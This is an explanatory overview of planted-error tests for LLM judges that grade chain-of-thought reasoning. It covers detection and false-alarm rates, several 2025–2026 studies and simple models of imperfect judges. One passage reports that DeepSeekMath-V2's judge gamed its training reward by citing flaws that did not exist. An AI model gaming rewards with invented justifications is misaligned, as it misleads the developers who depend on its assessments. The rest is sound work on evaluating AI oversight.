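# How LLM judges respond to errors planted in chain-of-thought reasoning

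## What is a planted-error test of an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to accept, reject or grade a solution written by another model, called the solver. Solvers working on mathematics or science usually write out intermediate steps before they state an answer. These steps are called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought (CoT).

A planted-error test measures whether a judge catches mistakes in chain-of-thought reasoning. The experimenter takes a correct solution, puts a mistake into one or more of its steps and gives the result to the judge. The same judge also receives the original solution as a control. Because the experimenter made the mistake, there is little doubt that it exists or where it is. If the test used mistakes that solvers made on their own, a person would first have to find and label each one.

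*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges with planted errors, traces the use of language models as judges to Zheng and colleagues (2023). That earlier study found that GPT-4's verdicts on open-ended conversation correlated well with human preferences. This is weak evidence that a model can judge reasoning, because it may predict quite well which of two chat replies people will like and still be poor at checking whether one line of a calculation follows from the line above it.

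### Where judges read reasoning

Researchers have mostly scored solvers on final answers, since ordinary software can compare a number with an answer key. But a solver can reach the right answer through bad steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a sampled solution only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning chain.

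Developers also use judges to filter training data. They often train one model on another model's reasoning chains and want to remove the bad ones first. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes a filter in which Gemini 1.5 Pro read chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Gemini had to label a chain GOOD if it was complete, relevant and justified the answer, and BAD if it was incomplete, trivial or used the given answer in its own justification. The filter removed only a few examples. Nearly all the chains may have been sound, or the judge may have let flawed ones through. A planted-error test of the judge would help to show which. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter with much stricter criteria. A judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only the samples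 that scored 5 on every count.

The third use is in reinforcement learning, where a solver receives a numerical reward for each solution it produces and training makes it favour the kinds of solution that scored higher. An answer key can supply the reward for a sum but not for a proof. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among the tasks for which developers fall back on learned rewards, including LLM judges, and calls such rewards fragile. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to give a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic held but with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They used that score as the reward for a proof-writing solver. A missed error does more damage here than when the judge serves as a metric, because the solver is rewarded for the flawed proof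 and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

Shao and colleagues also found that their judge could earn full reward during training by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing problems that did not exist. They added a second model to check that the cited problems were real.

### One problem, four solutions

In a small word problem, a teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 18 pencils, which leaves 30. Wen and colleagues give each solution two separate marks of 0 or 1, one for whether the chain is correct and one for whether the answer is correct, which makes four kinds of solution. The table shows an example of each, with the verdicts of two imaginary judges that carry out their checks without error. The careful judge checks every step as well as the answer, while the answer-only judge works out 30 and compares it with the solution's answer.

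| Steps | Answer | The solution | Careful judge | Answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 30. | Accepts | Accepts |
| Right | Wrong | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 20. | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 18 = 28. Answer: 28. | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong | Right | 4 × 12 = 46. 48 − 18 = 30. Answer: 30. | Rejects | Accepts |

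The judges disagree only about the solution with wrong steps and a right answer, a combination that goes by the name "valid answer, invalid reasoning". An experimenter who used only the solution ending in 28 could report that the answer-only judge caught every planted error, although that judge never looked at the multiplication. (If the instructions told a judge to mark the steps and disregard the stated answer, the solution ending in 20 would separate the two as well. Judges that accept or reject whole solutions have no reason to let it pass.)

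To make an informative test solution, the experimenter changes 48 to 46 in one line and leaves everything after it alone. The next line still uses 48, which no longer follows from anything before it, so the chain no longer supports its conclusion. Mittal and Arike built their test items this way. They started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which people have labelled each step, and picked 450 chains that had at least eight steps, all labelled positive. In each chain, they chose a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it looked plausible but did not follow from the step before. They left all the other steps unchanged, including the last.

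Researchers plant errors, rather than rely on the ones solvers already make, partly because the reasoning and the answer in natural solutions tend to be right or wrong together. Wen and colleagues assume in their theory that a correct chain leads to a correct answer more often than an incorrect chain does. Suppose that of 1,000 natural solutions, 600 are right throughout, 350 have wrong steps and a wrong answer, and 50 have wrong steps and a right answer. The answer-only judge would then agree with the careful judge on 950 of them. It would look excellent on that sample, and the 50 cases that reveal its flaw would be easy to dismiss as noise.

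*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorts real solutions into the same four groups and compares the rewards each group received in training, from a check of the final answer and from two models trained to score individual steps. Lucky guesses received about the same rewards as good solutions. Unlike LLM judges, the step-scoring models do not answer a written instruction, so the result is only a reason to suspect that judges make the same mistake.

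### Counting the verdicts

Four quantities describe how a judge does on a planted-error test.

- The **pass rate** is the share of solutions that the judge accepts.
- The **detection rate** is the share of corrupted solutions that the judge flags as faulty.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of clean controls that the judge flags as faulty.
- **Net discrimination** is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

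For a judge that can only accept or reject, the detection rate is 100% minus the pass rate on corrupted solutions, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the pass rate on clean controls. Subtract one from the other and the hundreds cancel:

net discrimination = pass rate on clean controls − pass rate on corrupted solutions

So net discrimination is simply how far the pass rate falls when the errors go in.

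In a test with 100 corrupted solutions and 100 clean controls, a judge that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. It also flags all 100 controls, so its net discrimination is 100 − 100 = 0. A judge that accepts everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flags 70% of solutions at random scores about 70 − 70 = 0. A judge that flags 80 of the corrupted solutions and 10 of the controls has a lower detection rate than the judge that rejects everything, but it scores 80 − 10 = 70 points and is the only useful judge of the four.

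The same holds when a judge supplies rewards. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a short proof for GRPO, a common training method that samples several solutions to one problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest of its group. If the judge gives every solution in the group the same score, high or low, that score does not affect how the solutions rank.

Real judges show the problem in a milder form. In one experiment, Mittal and Arike gave three models the opening steps of a chain of reasoning plus one further step, and asked whether that step followed. They ran every item twice, once with the original step and once with a corrupted version.

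| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the best detection rate and the worst net discrimination. It caught more faulty steps partly because it flagged more steps of every kind. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 steps were faulty, DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag about 95 of the faulty steps and about 266 of the 900 sound ones, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. o4-mini would flag about 92 faulty steps and 94 sound ones.

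Telling the judge which step to check also makes its task easier than in practice, where it gets the whole solution. When Mittal and Arike gave the three judges complete chains and asked them to locate the first error, the judges reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of the flawless chains. Their detection rates were still between 88% and 95%. The best net discrimination had dropped to 53.8 points, which the detection rates alone would not show.

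The phrase "false positive" refers to opposite errors in different papers. Shao and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that a model accepts, while Mittal and Arike use it for a sound step that a judge flags.

### The origin of the method

The practice of damaging a reasoning chain to see the effect grew out of a question about solvers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the steps a model writes down affect its answer, or whether the answer is already settled without them. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, collected 100 chains for each problem in eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and altered the chains in several ways.

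In one experiment, each chain was cut off after every sentence in turn, and the model was asked for a final answer to see how often it matched the answer after the full chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In another test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the solver's chain of thought to introduce a mistake, and the solver continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The solver then calculated 6%, did not find it among the answer choices, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues counted a changed answer as a sign that the solver was using its chain, and an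 unchanged answer as a sign that it was not.

A judge-side test uses the same edit to measure something else. The judge did not write the chain and does not have to continue it, only decide whether it is sound. Every item therefore has a correct verdict, which Lanham and colleagues did not have or need. The damaged chains can differ too. In Lanham and colleagues' test, the solver wrote a new continuation after the mistake, which tends to produce something like the pencil solution that ends in 28. Mittal and Arike kept the later steps unchanged, which gives the solution that ends in 30.

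Two studies from 2026 tested how solvers respond to altered reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partly written solutions to school word problems. An arithmetic error in the given part cut average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%, with most of the harm among small models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of nine reasoning models in seven ways, and the models usually still reached the right answer.

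Neither result shows how well a model would judge a solution, because both studies score the final answer. In one example from Aravindan and Kejriwal, the given steps contain the line 40 − 7 = 89. Mistral Large redid the calculation and reached the correct total of 113 without pointing out the faulty line, which earned it full credit as a solver. A judge would have failed if it had worked out 113 in the same way, found that it matched the stated answer and accepted the solution. Conversely, a model that builds on a wrong number when told to finish a solution might well flag that number when told to check it.

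## How does the pass rate change as wrong sentences are added?

Pass rates did not fall steadily as more sentences were made false, according to what seems to be the only test of this on reasoning chains, reported in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Tu, Ni and Bi added four true sentences to each chain, then made them false one by one. By far the largest drop came when the four sentences were added, before any had been made false.

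### Verdicts with and without the reasoning chain

A simpler comparison came before the test with false sentences. A solver answered a question, and a judge then saw the question and answer, either alone or with the solver's reasoning chain. The judge had to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The pass rate is the share of answers it marked "certain". The questions came from two factual datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH500. Tu and colleagues classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak, based on how well each model answered Natural Questions itself.

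Seeing the chain of thought made most of the weak judges more lenient. In one run, the solver Qwen3-14B answered 31.2% of the questions from Natural Questions correctly. The judge Qwen3-8B accepted 59.8% of its answers without the chain and 90.8% with it, and wrong answers accounted for about 25 of the 31 added percentage points. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose only from 45.2% to 51.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 14.0% to 10.4%.

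Verdicts on 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to MATH500 problems include both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Tu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no chain | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers rejected, no chain | Right answers rejected, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
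| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |

When shown the chain, the two Qwen judges accepted every right answer and more than 80% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 11 more wrong answers than it did without the chain, but it also rejected 13 more right ones. The same thing happened on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where seeing the chain made it switch from accepting a correct answer to rejecting it in 14% of all samples. The division into strong and weak judges does not predict these results very well. The strong DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted nearly all the wrong answers with or without a chain, whereas the weak Llama3-8B made fewer mistakes of both kinds when it could read the steps.

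Strong judges also became lenient when the chains came from a better solver. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions correctly. Its chains raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 52.8% to 91.6%, and GPT-4o accepted about 87% of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 48.8% to 69.8%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They may be right, but chains from two solvers differ in many other ways, including length and vocabulary.

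Seeing the chain of thought can also raise the pass rate when a model judges its own work. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own Natural Questions answers when it judged each one straight after answering. As a separate judge of Qwen3-8B's answers, the same model accepted 61.7% with the chain and 53.7% without it.

### Four sentences, made false one at a time

To separate how smoothly a chain reads from whether its contents are true, Tu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 Natural Questions and inserted the same passage of four unrelated common-sense statements into every chain. They then changed the statements one after another, always in the same order.

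| Statement in the passage | Change that makes it false |
|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days | 365 becomes 100 |
| Water freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C | 0 becomes 10 |
| Adults typically have 206 bones | 206 becomes 100 |
| The Pacific is the largest ocean and Everest the tallest mountain | "largest" becomes "smallest" |

The next table gives the pass rates in per cent with the passage at the beginning of the chain. In "No chain", the judge saw only the question and the answer. "Vanilla" is the solver's unaltered chain, and "Basic-All" is the same chain with the four true statements in front. In "Wrong-1" the first statement is false, in "Wrong-2" the first two, in "Wrong-3" the first three and in "Wrong-All" all four.

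| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 63.0 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Vanilla | 91.0 | 87.4 | 97.2 | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| Basic-All | 61.0 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong-1 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 95.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong-2 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrong-3 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 87.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Wrong-All | 47.6 | 53.2 | 95.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

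From Vanilla to Basic-All, the pass rates of four of the five judges fell by 23 to 30 points, although the added sentences were true. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the break in the flow of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B fell by 43.4 points from Vanilla to Wrong-All, but 30.0 of those points had already been lost in Basic-All. Basic-All, not Vanilla, is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of errors, because it has the same interruption without the planted falsehoods.

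Measured against Basic-All, the pass rate changed by the following number of points.

| Judge | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false | 4 false | Average change per false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.2 | −9.6 | −8.8 | −13.4 | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | −3.0 | −6.6 | −5.8 | −4.8 | −1.20 |
| Llama3-8B | +2.2 | −4.2 | −5.2 | +2.4 | +0.60 |
| GPT-4o | −5.0 | −9.8 | −10.6 | +5.0 | +1.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.25 |

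Only Qwen3-8B's pass rate falls roughly steadily as false statements are added, and even it rises a little at the third. Llama3-8B and GPT-4o accepted more answers with four false statements than with none. Averaged over the five judges, the pass rate drops from 69.7% with the original chain to 46.2% with four true statements, and is then 44.6%, 40.0%, 40.0% and 43.9% as one, two, three and all four of the statements are made false. Inserting four true statements therefore lowered the average pass rate by 23.5 points, and making them false never lowered it by more than about 6 more.

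Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. With 500 questions, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a change of one or two points means little. The comparisons are probably somewhat more precise than that figure suggests, because every condition used the same questions. GPT-4o's gain of 15.6 points between Wrong-3 and Wrong-All is much too large to be due to chance.

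DeepSeek-V3.1's results show almost nothing about the effect of the error count. The model already rejected 99% of the answers when the passage was true, so its pass rate could hardly fall further. With Basic-All as the clean control, its net discrimination is at most 1 point, far below what Mittal and Arike measured for the same model. Their task was very different, and the low figure here does not mean that the model fails to recognise a false sentence.

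Only the second false statement lowered the pass rate of all five judges. Two errors may be easier to notice than one, or a freezing point of 10 °C may be easier to notice than an orbit of 100 days. The test results don't show which explanation is right, because the statements always turned false in the same order. Measuring the effect of the number of errors alone would require varying which statements were false at each count.

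Tu and colleagues conclude that adding more false statements does not produce a consistent trend in the pass rate. They suggest that the type or quality of the errors may also matter, but leave the question to future work.

### A mismatch in the printed passages

The irregular results for Wrong-All may be due to a labelling mistake. The appendix prints the passage used in each condition, and the last two do not match their labels. The passage labelled Wrong-3 contains four false statements, including that the Pacific is the smallest ocean, while the one labelled Wrong-All contains three and correctly calls the Pacific the largest. Either someone swapped the passages when preparing the appendix, or the two sets of results are in the wrong order.

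If the passages are printed as the judges saw them, the results for Wrong-3 and Wrong-All must be swapped. All five judges' pass rates with four false statements would then be below their Basic-All rates, by 8.8, 5.8, 5.2, 10.6 and 1.0 points in the order of the table. This seems much more plausible than GPT-4o's pass rate rising once every statement in the passage is false. But GPT-4o's results would still be irregular, because its pass rate would rise from 8.6% with two false statements to 23.4% with three, then fall to 7.8% with four.

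So the pass rate shows no steady trend whichever order is right, but whether four errors can raise a judge's pass rate above the control depends on the order. As printed, the two passages differ by a single word. It would be strange for one word to change GPT-4o's pass rate by 15.6 points, and the easiest way to check would be to repeat the experiment with other statements.

### Sentences at the beginning or at the end

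Tu and colleagues also tested six judges with the passage at the end of the chain, just before the answer. In the table below, "true" stands for Basic-All and "false" for Wrong-All, and the figures are pass rates in per cent.

| Judge | Beginning, true | Beginning, false | Change | End, true | End, false | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 47.6 | −13.4 | 86.0 | 76.2 | −9.8 |
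| Qwen3-14B | 58.0 | 53.2 | −4.8 | 81.6 | 67.8 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 71.6 | −3.2 | 88.8 | 81.8 | −7.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.8 | 95.2 | +2.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 23.4 | +5.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 | +8.2 |

All six judges accepted more answers when the passage came last. Tu and colleagues compare this to the way people read, distrusting everything that follows an early mistake but still trusting the steps that come before a mistake at the end.

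The true passage casts doubt on that explanation. It contains no mistakes, yet it too did more damage at the beginning, where it cost Qwen3-8B 30 points, against 5 at the end. Once each position has its own control, the false statements do not have a consistently larger effect at the beginning. They lowered the pass rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by more at the end, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell only there. Most of the placement effect therefore seems to come from interrupting the chain before it has started. (The doubt over the printed passages applies to the columns for four false statements here as well.)

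With one wrong sentence, the effect depends even less on whether it comes at the beginning or the end. The pass rate of Qwen3-8B fell by 2.2 points with the sentence at the beginning and 3.8 with it at the end, that of Qwen3-14B by 3.0 and 5.0, and that of GPT-4o by 5.0 and 3.4.

### What a lower pass rate means in this test

Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of the 500 questions correctly, so 224 answers were right and 276 were wrong before any errors were planted. This figure does not measure how many of the chains were sound, but most of the chains behind the 276 wrong answers presumably already contained a mistake. A Wrong-1 chain therefore contains one planted falsehood in addition to an unknown number of the model's own errors.

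The inserted sentences also don't change the answer, and the judge's only task was to grade the answer. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have passed 44.8% of the answers in every condition. In the pencil example, a careful judge had to check the steps as well. Tu and colleagues say explicitly that their aim is different, and they count it as a mistake when a judge rejects a correct answer because of flawed reasoning.

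This makes a fall in the pass rate hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted nothing once two or more statements were false, so it must have rejected all 224 right answers. Qwen3-8B's pass rate dropped from 91.0% to 47.6%, close to the true share of right answers. It may have become better at its task, or it may have started rejecting right and wrong answers alike, and the overall pass rate is compatible with both. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from correctly answered solutions and making one kind of edit in each version, but it does not vary the number of errors.

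False remarks about oceans and bones would test only part of what a judge of reasoning has to do, even if all the answers had been right. If the pencil solution began with the claim that water freezes at 10 °C, the steps 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 18 = 30 would still support the answer. If the second step were 48 − 12 = 36 instead, every equation would be true, but the step would be wrong because the teacher handed out 18 pencils, not 12. A judge that looked only for false sentences would object to the harmless remark and pass the faulty step. A drop in pass rate between Basic-All and a Wrong condition is therefore evidence that a judge notices falsehood, but not that it checks whether the steps lead to the answer.

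Tu and colleagues raise a more general doubt, that a model which cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. They argue that checking a chain requires knowledge of the subject and the ability to spot subtle logical errors across many steps. This is convincing for factual questions, since a judge that does not know who wrote a book will not notice when a reasoning step names the wrong author. It is less convincing for arithmetic, where a judge can check one line without knowing the final answer.

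The test is also limited because the judges gave one-word verdicts without first working through the chain. A judge that writes out its own check before answering might react quite differently as errors are added. All six models in the insertion test date from 2024 or 2025, and they do not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest to mislead on Natural Questions.

### Other studies that vary the number of errors

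The nearest comparison comes from medicine. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) asked judges to count the clinically significant errors in a radiology report by comparing it with a correct one. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 planted exactly one, two or three errors in each report, either by adding false findings or by leaving out real ones. GPT-4.1 also checked that each change was medically plausible, but an expert who read 100 of the altered reports found 6 implausible.

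The judges found most of the invented findings, however many there were. They did worse on missing findings, and all of them reported too few when a report lacked more than one. For GPT-4.1 mini, Bologna and colleagues give a Kendall correlation between the planted and reported numbers of errors of 0.87 to 0.91 for invented findings and 0.74 or 0.75 for missing ones, depending on the prompt. The correlation is 1 when the two numbers always rank the reports in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

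In the same study, the judges read chest X-ray reports in which experts had marked naturally occurring errors. Most combinations of model and prompt reported too many errors when the experts had found fewer than six, and too few when they had found more. The estimates rose with the experts' count, but by too little.

This is better evidence that judges are sensitive to the number of errors than anything in the insertion test, although it comes from an easier task. The judges of radiology reports had a correct version to compare with, which someone judging a new solution usually lacks. Bologna and colleagues also measured error counts rather than pass rates, and a judge that finds two of three errors has miscounted but would still be right to reject the report.

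Error counts can also be unreliable because a judge may adjust its count to match a number suggested in the prompt. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage with four language errors in which GPT-4o found only one. When the prompt suggested that there were six, GPT-4o reported six, but the five additions were trivial or not errors. In another passage with four errors, a Claude model reported eleven, then only two when the prompt suggested two. These cases were picked for illustration, but they show why the prompt in such a test should not reveal how many errors were planted.

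*ROSCOE* (2022) did not test LLM judges, but introduced a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, many of which compare numerical representations of the steps with the problem text. It put up to three errors into mathematical and deductive chains and measured how well each score tracked the number of errors. The scores based on meaning behaved consistently on both kinds of chain, while older text-comparison scores fluctuated and correlated only weakly with the number of errors. These scores always produce a number and cannot stop at the first mistake, as an LLM judge might, so the results do not show how a judge would decide.

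No experiment on reasoning chains seems to have started from correct solutions, added one, two, three or more errors to steps on which the answer depends, and recorded how often an LLM judge accepts the result. Mittal and Arike varied the amount of damage by deleting steps, which leaves gaps in a chain rather than adding wrong sentences. Planted-error tests tend to use one error per item. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges for clinical notes, planted exactly one error in each altered note and acknowledges that real notes contain several, so its results cannot show how a judge behaves when errors interact.

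## What pass-rate curve would a careful judge produce?

If the task is to accept only solutions without errors, a perfect judge passes every chain that has no errors and rejects all others. Its pass rate drops from 100% to 0% at the first error and stays at 0% as more errors are added.

Wen and colleagues ask the judge for CoT-Pass@k whether the solution is "logically sound and free of errors in reasoning" (prompt reprinted in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*). *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a similar rule in a two-part judge. One part proposes possible errors, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be real and substantial. The judge accepts or rejects the solution based on the highest estimate, so one serious error is enough for rejection but a long list of trivial complaints is not.

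If a judge has to accept or reject each chain, a pass rate that falls gradually as errors are added means that the judge accepted some chains with one error and rejected them only when they had more. A gradual decline would be a sign of good judgment if the judge were giving marks, because worse solutions should get lower marks. For example, on the 0-to-7 scale in *RefGrader* (2025), a study of LLM judges for competition proofs, a perfect proof earns 7 and one with a small flaw earns 5.

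The rule also depends on what counts as an error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an LLM judge that gave near-zero scores to solutions that tried a wrong approach, dropped it and then proved the result correctly. Human markers graded only the final argument. A planted error should therefore be one that the rest of the chain depends on and does not retract.

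### Three imperfect judges

The three models below are simple illustrations rather than published results. Each has a false-alarm rate f of 5%, and k is the number of errors.

An **inattentive judge** reads every step but catches each error only with chance d, independently of the others. It accepts a chain if it raises no false alarm and misses all k errors:

pass rate = (1 − f)(1 − d)^k

The table uses d = 30%.

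A **part-time checker** ignores the steps in half of its judgments. In the other half it catches each error with a chance of 60%, so it misses each with a chance of 40%:

pass rate = (1 − f)(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4^k)

A **forgiving judge** notices each error with a chance of 80% but rejects the chain only if it notices at least two. The two terms in the second bracket are the chances of noticing no errors and exactly one:

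pass rate = (1 − f)(0.2^k + k × 0.8 × 0.2^(k − 1))

The pass rates below are in per cent. The second column shows a judge that catches every error but has the same false-alarm rate as the others.

| Errors | Catches everything | Inattentive | Part-time checker | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 55.1 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 50.5 | 9.9 |
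| 4 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 48.7 | 2.6 |

### Slope, plateau and threshold

With one error per chain, the inattentive judge and the part-time checker have the same pass rate, but they need different remedies. The inattentive judge may only need to read more thoroughly, while the part-time checker has to be made to read the steps at all. Their pass rates differ by 8.5 points at two errors per chain and by 26 points at four. A test with 100 chains at each error count has a standard error of up to 5 points, so it would probably detect the 26-point difference but not the 8.5-point one.

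Dividing each pass rate by the one before it makes the shapes of the curves easier to see. For the inattentive judge, the ratio is always 0.70, because each extra error removes the same share of the chains that still pass. For the part-time checker, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.83, 0.92 and 0.96, and the pass rate levels off at 47.5% because extra errors don't affect the judgments it makes without checking the steps. For the forgiving judge, the ratio starts at 1.00 and then drops to 0.36, 0.29 and 0.26.

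The forgiving judge is the easiest to misread because at one error its net discrimination is zero, the same as for a blind judge that never looks at the steps. At four errors, however, it rejects more than 97% of the chains. The single-edit audit of CoT-Pass@k found that judges accepted chains with one wrong number about as often as clean ones. That result alone fits a forgiving judge as well as a blind one, but the audit also reports evidence against the judges being forgiving.

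A judge's instructions can tell it to accept small errors. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told the people marking its proofs to accept any proof worth at least 5 points out of 7, and to deduct one point for a small computational mistake that is easy to fix. Under that rule, a proof with two such mistakes passes, but one with three fails. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) told LLM judges to be extremely strict with proofs and object to any computational error, however small. For calculations, it let them allow minor slips if the method and the final answer were right. A judge that followed the calculation prompt would accept many chains with a planted slip, so a flat pass-rate curve would reflect its instructions rather than a failure to notice errors.

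### What the measured curves can settle

Tu and colleagues report the curves to compare with these models, but their judges assessed the answer, not the steps. The formulas have to use their pass rate with four true statements as an estimate of 1 − f, although many of the rejections in that condition were correct because the answer was wrong.

Qwen3-8B has the most regular curve. The table compares its pass rates with three fits, again in per cent. The inattentive judge now has a 6% chance of catching each error. The part-time checker still skips half of its checks, and in the other half it has a 13% chance of catching each error. The forgiving judge has a 22.5% chance of noticing each error.

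| False statements | Measured | Inattentive | Part-time checker | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 47.6 |

The first two fits are never more than half a percentage point apart, far less than the standard error of the measured values. These data are therefore not enough to distinguish an inattentive judge, which reads everything badly, from a part-time checker, which skips half of its checks. The two fits would separate clearly only with many more errors per chain. With twenty errors, the inattentive judge would pass 18% of the chains and the part-time checker would pass 32%.

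The forgiving judge fits less well because its pass rate at two errors is 6.5 points too high. This is only weak evidence against it, since the statements always turned false in the same order. If the results for three and four false statements were swapped by mistake, as the printed passages suggest, Qwen3-8B's pass rate actually falls to 47.6% at three errors and rises to 52.2% at four, which looks more like a plateau.

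Qwen3-14B's pass rate drops from 58.0% to 51.4% at two errors and then stays close to that level. This also looks like a plateau, but an inattentive judge that catches 3% of errors would produce pass rates within about 3 points of every value. DeepSeek-V3.1 starts at 1.0%, which is too low for its curve to show a pattern.

None of the three models can explain the pass rates of both GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, or of either one alone. In each model, another error can give the judge a reason to reject but never a reason to accept, so the pass rate cannot rise. GPT-4o's pass rate stays quite close to that of an inattentive judge with a 25% chance of catching each error up to three errors, but then jumps from 7.8% to 23.4%, where the model predicts 5.8%. Llama3-8B's pass rate rises from 87.6% to 95.2%, or about four standard errors. Swapping the last two results does not remove either rise.

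### Errors that are not equally easy to see

All three models give every error the same chance of being noticed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found that almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed among the chains. Suppose half of all errors are blatant and half are subtle, and a judge has a 90% chance of catching each blatant error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. If each planted error is drawn at random from the whole set, the curve is the same as for an inattentive judge with d = 50%, and 5.9% of chains with four errors pass. If each chain contains only one kind of error, 31.2% pass, because most chains with four subtle errors still get through. If the experimenter always adds a subtle error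 first and a blatant one second, the pass rate is 85.5% with one error and about 9% with two. The judge then appears to tolerate one error but not two, even though it rejects every chain in which it catches an error. The curves of Tu and colleagues could contain false thresholds of this kind.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the mathematics for a related case, in which a judge checks one faulty answer k times instead of checking k errors once. If the judge's chance α of accepting a faulty answer varies between faulty answers, the probability that all k checks accept is the average of α^k. For two or more checks, this is larger than the kth power of the average α. The faulty answers that survive the early checks are mostly those the judge tends to miss, so later checks catch a smaller share.

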